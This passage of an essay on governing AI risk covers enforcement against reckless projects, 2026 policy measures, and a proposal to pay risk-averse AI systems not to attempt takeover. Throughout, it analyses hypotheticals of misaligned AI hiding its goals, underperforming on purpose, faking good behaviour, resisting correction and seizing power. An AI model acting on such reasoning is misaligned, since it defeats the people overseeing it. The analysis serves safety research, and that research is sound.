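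Meeting that proviso is most of the difficulty. Each government has to be sure that Consensus-1 actually has its stated goal, and it would have to rely on its own AI to check. A misaligned negotiator could slip its own goals into the joint design if it was better at hiding them than the other side was at finding them. In the scenario's darker ending, two misaligned systems design a shared successor that serves them instead of their governments, and it wipes out humanity.

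Even a faithful enforcer would only preserve the terms the parties had bargained for. If one side won half of everything by threatening to destroy the world, Consensus-1 would protect that side's half forever. Nobody could correct a badly drafted clause either, unless the treaty allowed amendments.

### Whether people would let good AI defend them

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with at least the breadth of human abilities. He argues that in many scenarios, powerful, well-behaved AGI would not protect people from dangerous AGI. Attack may be easier than defence, the defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust the good AGI enough to let it act.

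Suppose a bank's AI discovers that an unaligned AI is copying itself onto poorly protected computers around the world. The bank's AI could break into the same computers and delete the copies, but that would involve thousands of crimes in dozens of countries. The bank's managers would also have to take the warning on trust, because they cannot check whether it is true. They say no, and an obedient AI respects their decision, while the unaligned AI can act without anyone's permission.

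In a comment, Max Ra quoted an earlier passage by Byrnes that lists other advantages of an out-of-control AI. It can steal, lie, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts, and it doesn't have to coordinate people who disagree.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. He sees three remaining options, all extreme:

- Forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI.
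- Defending the world with a friendly AGI that does not accept correction, so that nobody can order it to stand down.
- Building a massive defence against all AGI after a catastrophe has changed people's minds.

Consensus-1 resembles the friendly AGI that nobody can order to stand down. Byrnes thinks people are unlikely to take any of these measures, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AI so aggressively and partly because an imperfect attempt could be disastrous.

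otto.barten and Martin reach a similar conclusion by asking what the law would allow. A security company's AI could defend its clients' systems but might have few legal options beyond them. A police AI could act only after someone broke the law, and only on its own territory. An army's AI could act abroad, but the other country might treat that as an act of war. An unaligned AI that took power through legal persuasion would give the police no grounds to intervene at all.

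A defensive AI's legal status also gives it access to public money, official communication channels and the cooperation of the authorities, whereas a fugitive AI has to steal or buy what it needs. Governments can widen their powers, as many have in wartime, although otto.barten and Martin note that looser rules for defensive AI could endanger citizens. Byrnes's argument is strongest for private users during a fast attack and weaker for a government that has 99 times the attacker's resources and has decided in advance what its AI may do.

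The number of places to defend matters too. Several imperfect barriers can protect one target very well. If an attack has to get past four independent barriers that each stop 80% of attacks, only 0.16% succeed. But if an AI could take over through any one of four routes, such as hacking, biological weapons, robots or persuasion, and each route's defence independently has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only 81%.

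Commenting on the post, Seth Herd said that such defences might work against AGI but not against an AI that could innovate and plan at a superhuman level. He expected them to provide months or years of extra safety. otto.barten replied that researchers disagree widely about how powerful AI will become and how it might attack, and that for now people should plan for either attackers or defenders having the advantage.

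### What the control could cost

An authority strong enough to stop every reckless actor could also stop anyone it disliked. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least to keep out actors that value power for its own sake, and he finds this frightening. He compares such control to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

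He worries partly that people will support the control they imagine and get something else, such as totalitarian rule, or merely an incompetent authority that protects established interests, makes every culture alike and ends experiment and discovery. The control might also fail, because new competitors can arise inside any institution, including the enforcing one, and officials who start by valuing power as a means may come to value it for itself.

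Suppose that unrestrained competition has a 20% chance of ruining the future, and that enforcement reduces this to 5% but adds a risk of permanent tyranny. Enforcement is worthwhile if that added risk is below about 16%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the comparison shows why proving that competition is dangerous isn't enough to justify enforcement.

Carlsmith also suggests that a world of power maximisers might be less bleak than people assume. Its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and they might be conscious, if consciousness comes with any sufficiently sophisticated mind. He still thinks we shouldn't let such a world happen, because the chance that it would be terrible is too great.

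After Carlsmith's talk, an audience member proposed a narrower rule that would allow every kind of value except power maximisation. Carlsmith thought this would help if the range of dangerous values turned out to be small. A narrow ban needs less surveillance and gives officials fewer excuses to interfere. But another questioner pointed out that the first power maximisers would probably be only partial ones. A law against AI that values growth above everything else is easy to write, but officials would struggle to distinguish a company whose AI values growth somewhat too much from an ordinary ambitious company.

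In September 2026 a lawsuit claimed that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had illegally coordinated to slow down AI development, which could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Competition law exists because agreements between companies to hold back often harm their customers. A government that wants developers to agree on a safe pace will probably have to give them explicit permission.

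### Whether enforcers have to be reckless

Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war that kills everyone. If only an actor that doesn't mind such a war would order the bombing, a cautious majority cannot enforce anything against a determined state.

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, argues that a threat is credible if the enforcer would rather carry it out than let the violation pass. Contrary to a common claim, it need not hurt the target more than the enforcer. Suppose a strike would set the enforcer back by 10 points and the target by 5, but letting the target finish its project would set the enforcer back by 15. The threat to strike is credible even though the strike would hurt the enforcer twice as much as the target. A cautious state can therefore be a credible enforcer, as long as it considers the violation worse than the strike.

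By the same reasoning, a risky act of enforcement can be prudent. A strike with a 1% chance of causing a ruinous war leaves everyone safer if it stops a project with a 10% chance of ruin, but it is reckless if the project's risk is only 0.5%. Much depends on how well the enforcer can estimate both risks and on how much risk it will tolerate from a project. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. An enforcer that bombed a project for slightly exceeding that limit, at a 1% risk of war, would create more than 3,000 times as much risk as it removed.

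Enforcers are most likely to need something like recklessness when they rely on punishment. Once a forbidden project has succeeded, retaliation cannot undo it, so a cautious actor has little reason to retaliate and the threat is hard to believe. Slantchev's remedies for this problem include commitment and brinkmanship, the same methods Schelling described for those making threats.

Threats also raise a moral problem. In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Finkelstein (2022) asks whether a justified threat can make it permissible to carry out an act that would otherwise be wrong. Her examples include an old common-law rule that allowed officials and citizens to use deadly force against a suspected felon who ignored an order to stop. Even if the threat prevented many escapes, that probably would not justify killing a fleeing thief.

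Denial avoids most of this difficulty, because disabling a project prevents the harm and the enforcer has a reason to do it at the time. But an enforcer that acts early may attack over a danger that never arrives. In the late 1940s, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and no nuclear war has followed so far. People who think the world avoided one by luck may still agree with Russell. Others will conclude that carrying out the threat would have done more harm than the Soviet bomb has.

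### Enforcement at the end of 2026

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, with commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration has since added dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By the end of January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and a board committee will aim to review its compliance.

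Auditors could make it much easier to spot a dangerous project in time, at least inside those six companies. But the accord gives nobody the power to stop one, and none of the signatories is Chinese. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would go further. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, says he wanted independent audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. His plan would also let the government block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before each new level. David Sacks,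 who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that only large companies can afford. Eleven weeks after the September announcements, there were no new laws.

Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, although smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Six weeks is about 8% of the 18-month race between laboratories that Gan assumed. Unless other companies delay training too, a delay of this length mostly affects which company is ahead.

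In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, the main step between governments so far. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked what would count as an incident.

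Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. At the same summit, Trump said he would strongly oppose any global effort to regulate or limit AI, according to *APEC समिट* in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

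| Measure | Seeing the act in time | Knowing who is behind it | Halting it | Agreeing to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Inside six companies | Inside six companies | Only if the company chooses to | Voluntary |
| US–China incident channel | Only if the responsible side reports it | If the other side believes the report | No | On the channel, but not on what follows an alert |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | No known inspections | No | No | In principle |
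| US chip export rule | Partly, through licence applications | Partly | Slows some buyers | United States only |
| Amodei's proposed law | In the United States | In the United States | In the United States | Congress has not passed it |

The incident channel could prevent a war by mistake. If an American company's agents got loose in a Chinese power grid, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. But neither government has promised to switch anything off after such a call, or to let the other check that it has. Amodei's law would let the American government force its own developers to shut systems down, but China would still have to take Washington's word that it had done so.

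## Giving a gambler something to lose

Punishment cannot deter an AI that expects its developers to shut it down, because nobody can take anything more from it. People could give it something to lose by paying it a wage while it cooperates, which it would forfeit if it tried to seize power. The majority then doesn't have to copy the gamble or block it, because cooperating is a better option for the AI.

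People would have to offer a risk-neutral AI an enormous wage to keep it from attempting a takeover. Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AI, by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill (June 2026), uses the example of a paperclip maximiser with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. An attempt gives it half of all resources on average, so people would have to offer it more than half. That would give away most of what they wanted to protect, and the AI could use its payment to seize the rest. The AI might also doubt that anyone would hand over that much, in which case no offer would work.

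Forethought therefore wants developers to train AI systems to be risk-averse. If alignment then fails, people could buy their cooperation for a small sum.

### What a cautious AI would accept

The attitude Forethought recommends is constant absolute risk aversion. An AI with this attitude has satisfaction

u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw)

where w is its wealth in dollars, including the present value of payments it expects, and a measures how risk-averse it is. Forethought's main example sets a at 0.01. No wealth gives a satisfaction of 0, $100 gives 0.63 and $394 gives 0.98. Nothing gives more than 1, not even owning the universe.

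Suppose this AI has a 50% chance of taking over and would end up with nothing if it failed. Its average satisfaction from rebelling is 0.5. If it cooperates, people promise it x dollars, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This rearranges to e^(−0.01x) < 1/51, so x must be more than 100 × ln 51, or just over $393. (Forethought gives about $394.) More generally, if p is the AI's estimate of the chance of payment and q its estimate of the chance that a rebellion succeeds, the payment must exceed (1/a) × ln(p/(p − q)). For a risk-neutral AI, the payment must be a share of all resources greater than q/p.

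| Chance of payment | Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment if a = 0.01 | Payment if a = 0.000001 | Share a risk-neutral AI would want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | $393 | $3.93 million | 98% |
| 90% | 50% | $81 | $0.81 million | 56% |
| 99% | 90% | $240 | $2.4 million | 91% |
| 90% | 95% | No sum is enough | No sum is enough | No share is enough |

The AI with a = 0.000001 would look almost risk-neutral in a test with small stakes, since it is indifferent between $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. Yet it would accept about $700,000 instead of an even chance of $20 million or nothing, which is 93% less than the gamble's average value. Current models are much less cautious. When Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles worth $10 million on average, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up only about 15% of that value for certainty.

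The AI's existing wealth doesn't affect which gambles it accepts. Already owning w dollars multiplies the gap between its satisfaction and the maximum of 1 by e^(−aw) in every outcome, so the better option stays the same. By contrast, an AI whose satisfaction grew with the square root of its wealth would accept larger gambles as it got richer, so its wages could gradually make it bolder.

At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a permanent wage of about 10 cents a day, and $3.94 million is equivalent to about $1,000 a day. Copies of an AI may not care about one another's wages, so Forethought recommends paying every copy. A million copies would earn about $100,000 a day at the lower wage and $1 billion a day at the higher one. The higher wage is affordable only if each copy's work is worth more than $1,000 a day, which Forethought expects to be true of superintelligent AI.

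Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It cooperates if its risk-aversion parameter *a* is 0.01, but steals if *a* is above about 0.07, because it then prefers a nearly certain $10 to an uncertain $394. Trust would help here too, since an AI that was 99% sure of its wage would have no reason to prefer the theft.

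### Power and trust

A deal is possible only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully. An AI that is almost certain to win will therefore rebel, however risk-averse it is. Forethought hopes to make deals with earlier systems that are less sure of winning, and to use their work to align later ones. People could pay the earlier systems to reveal their real goals, find security flaws or watch other AI systems.

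They could also pay an AI not to underperform on purpose. Suppose that solving some safety problem would lower an AI's chance of taking over from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return, but the AI with a = 0.01 would want about $2.

Developers control nearly everything an AI sees, so it may have trouble telling a real offer from a test. Users will probably make fake offers too. Forethought suggests that companies start by actually paying, and then add public commitments, a channel that never carries fake offers, or a charitable trust with a legal duty to honour deals. Small payments help because a company can make them thousands of times and build a track record, which it can't do with a promise of half the universe.

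Trust could also protect the AI from bribery. If it sees a 51% chance that its developer will pay $394 and at most a 50% chance that a stranger will pay anything, the stranger cannot bribe it, however much the stranger offers. But a stranger with a better reputation than the developer could bribe it with very little.

### Problems that Forethought raises itself

One worry is that the AI would spend its wages on a rebellion. Forethought compares the payments to wine that a dictator gives his generals, which adds little to the power they already have from commanding troops. A second worry is that nobody should want an AI to care about money at all. Forethought replies that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources, so shaping that desire may be easier than removing it. The training might also change an AI's character in unexpected ways, such as making it timid or unambitious,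 and developers would have to test for this.

The formula itself also creates a problem, because satisfaction cannot rise above 1 but has no lower limit. An outcome as bad for the AI as losing $2,000 has a satisfaction of about −485 million. The AI would turn down any prize, however large, to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome. It might therefore seize power to rule out catastrophes.

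Forethought answers that such an AI cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe, which a successful takeover would prevent and a payment would soften. If a takeover attempt has a 50% chance of success and a cooperating AI has a 51% chance of being paid, attempting a takeover leaves a 10% chance of the full catastrophe, while cooperating leaves 9.8%. The AI therefore cooperates, but only if the payment can do some good by its own values in the world where the catastrophe happens.

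The same fear could make the AI disobey. If it is 90% sure it can soften a catastrophe, it will follow an instruction that makes the catastrophe up to about ten times as likely, but not an instruction that makes it a thousand times as likely. In the worst case, an AI that valued only human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to guard against a tiny risk of something worse. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare.

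A risk-averse AI dislikes unpredictable human decisions, and a takeover would also protect its plans from them. This benefit matters very little. In an example where a successful rebellion is worth 1,000 paperclips, people have to pay the AI only enough for 0.23 more paperclips to offset it.

Finally, a clever AI might decide that its attitude to risk is foolish, since it prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. Forethought argues that this preference is odd but consistent, so nobody could exploit the AI with a series of bets that guarantees it a loss. If the AI dislikes one gamble, it also dislikes a thousand independent repetitions of it, so thinking about the long run gives it no reason to change.

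### Whether training would work

Forethought is cautiously optimistic about training AIs to be risk-averse. Developers can calculate the right answer to a choice between gambles, but may be unable to tell whether a million lines of code follow their instructions. A wide range of risk aversion is also acceptable. A misaligned AI is tolerable if it is cautious enough, and the two values of a in the table differ by a factor of 10,000. Risk aversion may also be quick to learn, since GPT-4o chose cautiously in an earlier experiment after training on only 32 examples. Developers could then instil it before an AI starts to fake good behaviour.

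Later training might still gradually remove it. To prevent this, Forethought proposes paying AI systems throughout their ordinary training, so that each point of reward raises u by the same amount. If a is 0.01 and each point raises u by 0.2, the first four points earn about $22, $29, $41 and $69. Two certain points then pay $51, while an even chance of four points or none pays $161 or nothing. Both options earn the same reward on average, so training teaches the AI to treat a gamble worth $80 on average as no better than a certain $51. But an AI that cared only about reward and ignored the money would behave exactly the same way during training.

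Nobody can safely test whether the caution would hold when an AI had a real chance to take over, but researchers can test it with hypothetical sums much larger than those used in training. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes gambles and then offered it gambles with astronomical stakes. Training raised the share of safe, cooperative choices from 2.45% to between 46% and 67%, depending on the method. That is a large effect, but a system that rebelled in a third of its opportunities would not be safe. The caution carried over only partly to gambles with computing time, lives saved and a user's money.

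In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if they were always reading one. Statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than rules about what to do in a given situation. After training, the two Gemma models chose almost as cautiously without a description as they did when given one, while the two Qwen models improved much less.

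The training also had side effects. All four models came to prefer quick rewards more strongly, which could make delayed payments more expensive. If an AI discounts the future by 10% a year, a promise of about $633 in five years is worth $393 to it today. At 50% a year, the promise would have to be nearly $3,000 to be worth the same. The largest Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down favourable gambles close to its point of indifference.

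### What critics doubt

In the comments on Forethought's proposal, one critic thought that generalisation was probably the most important disagreement. An AI with badly misaligned goals might learn to be cautious about everything, including deals, and wait until it was sure to win. Thornley replied that he was not confident about generalisation either, but that the chance of success was high enough to justify larger experiments. He also thought it should be easy to get a risk-averse AI to reveal itself for $1,000. This seems right if the AI trusts the offer, but a suspicious AI might think revealing itself was its riskiest option.

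The same critic saw an advantage in risk-neutral AI, which might attempt a takeover while it was still weak and so warn people. A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a similar objection. The reply there was that an AI that reveals its misalignment for money also warns people, without the damage. The critic expected people to take a failed takeover much more seriously than evidence from a deal. That is plausible, but relying on such a warning means hoping that the first attempt fails.

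Alex Mallen also objected to Forethought's proposal because he thought people can buy work only as good as they can measure, which is a serious limit in safety research. He thought the plan could be a good backup if misalignment looks very likely, the AI has less than about an 80% chance of taking over, and people cannot pause development.

Steven Byrnes gave a more specific version of the measurement problem, in which a risk-averse AI advises people on how to align a much more powerful successor, and they cannot check the advice until it is too late. If they pay for plans they like, the AI will write plans to please them. Thornley would pay a basic wage whether or not people accepted the plan, and a bonus years later if it had worked. This removes the reward for pleasing people, but the AI has to believe that they will survive to pay the bonus and will still want to.

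Wei Dai pointed out that the developer is also a danger to the AI, because it might stop paying, whether by mistake or because of a change in politics. Over many years, that risk could exceed the one-time risk of a failed escape. Thornley answered that an AI with *a* = 0.01 cares little about anything beyond its next $400. At $10 a day it would earn that in 40 days, so dangers years away would hardly affect it.

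### AI whose makers leave the training out

A company or government that trains its own AI can ignore Forethought's advice, and people would then have to offer that AI as much as a risk-neutral agent would demand. A deal is sometimes still possible. An AI with only a 1% chance of taking over would accept slightly more than 1% of everything, which is about what the unaligned AI already holds in Christiano's example. The share it would demand becomes ruinously large as its chance of success grows, so the majority would still need enforcement to keep that chance small.

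Someone who steals or buys a risk-averse model could also retrain it. If 32 examples are enough to make a model cautious, a similar number might be enough to undo that.

A risk-averse AI would not restrain a reckless owner either. Forethought's proposal makes an AI cautious about its own money, but its employer could still pay it to take risks with other things, just as hedge funds pay cautious traders to take risks with the fund's money. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* also considers AI systems that adopt the attitudes of reckless users, and "responsibility gaps" in which nobody is accountable for the harm.

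### Bonds and insurance for people

Law and economics offer ways to give people something to lose. The company described earlier has $1 billion in assets, and its project would earn $100 million but has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The government could make the company deposit a bond, which it would lose if the damage occurred. The company's average loss would exceed its profit only if it had more than $10 billion at stake, so the bond would have to be more than $9 billion. Coal companies in the United States already have to post bonds before they mine, and they get the money back once they have restored the land.

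Few companies can put up $9 billion in advance, but with compulsory insurance they wouldn't have to. An insurer that covered the full damage would charge at least $500 million, and the company would drop the project. If a $30 million precaution cut the risk to 0.1%, the premium could fall to about $50 million, and the company could go ahead and still make $20 million. This works only if the insurer can judge the risk and pay the claim. American nuclear plants must carry insurance, but the law caps their liability, so the public bears part of the largest losses.

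Neither method works in the usual way for a disaster that leaves nobody to collect the money. Governments would have to penalise the danger before it caused harm. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of catching an unsafe project in time, and a company that is caught loses a $9 billion bond. Its average loss is $1.8 billion, far more than the project would earn. This works only if the inspectors have a clear standard of what counts as unsafe and the company cares about money.

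A leader who expects to lose office cares more about what happens afterwards. In the earlier example based on Goemans and Fey's model, a gamble raised a leader's chance of staying in office from 8% to 61%. Suppose a leader who declined the gamble and lost office was guaranteed a safe retirement, while one who gambled and lost got nothing. Declining would be better for the leader if retirement was worth more than about 58% as much as staying in office. Immunity from prosecution and a comfortable exile might be worth that much to some leaders, but their successors would have to keep the promise.
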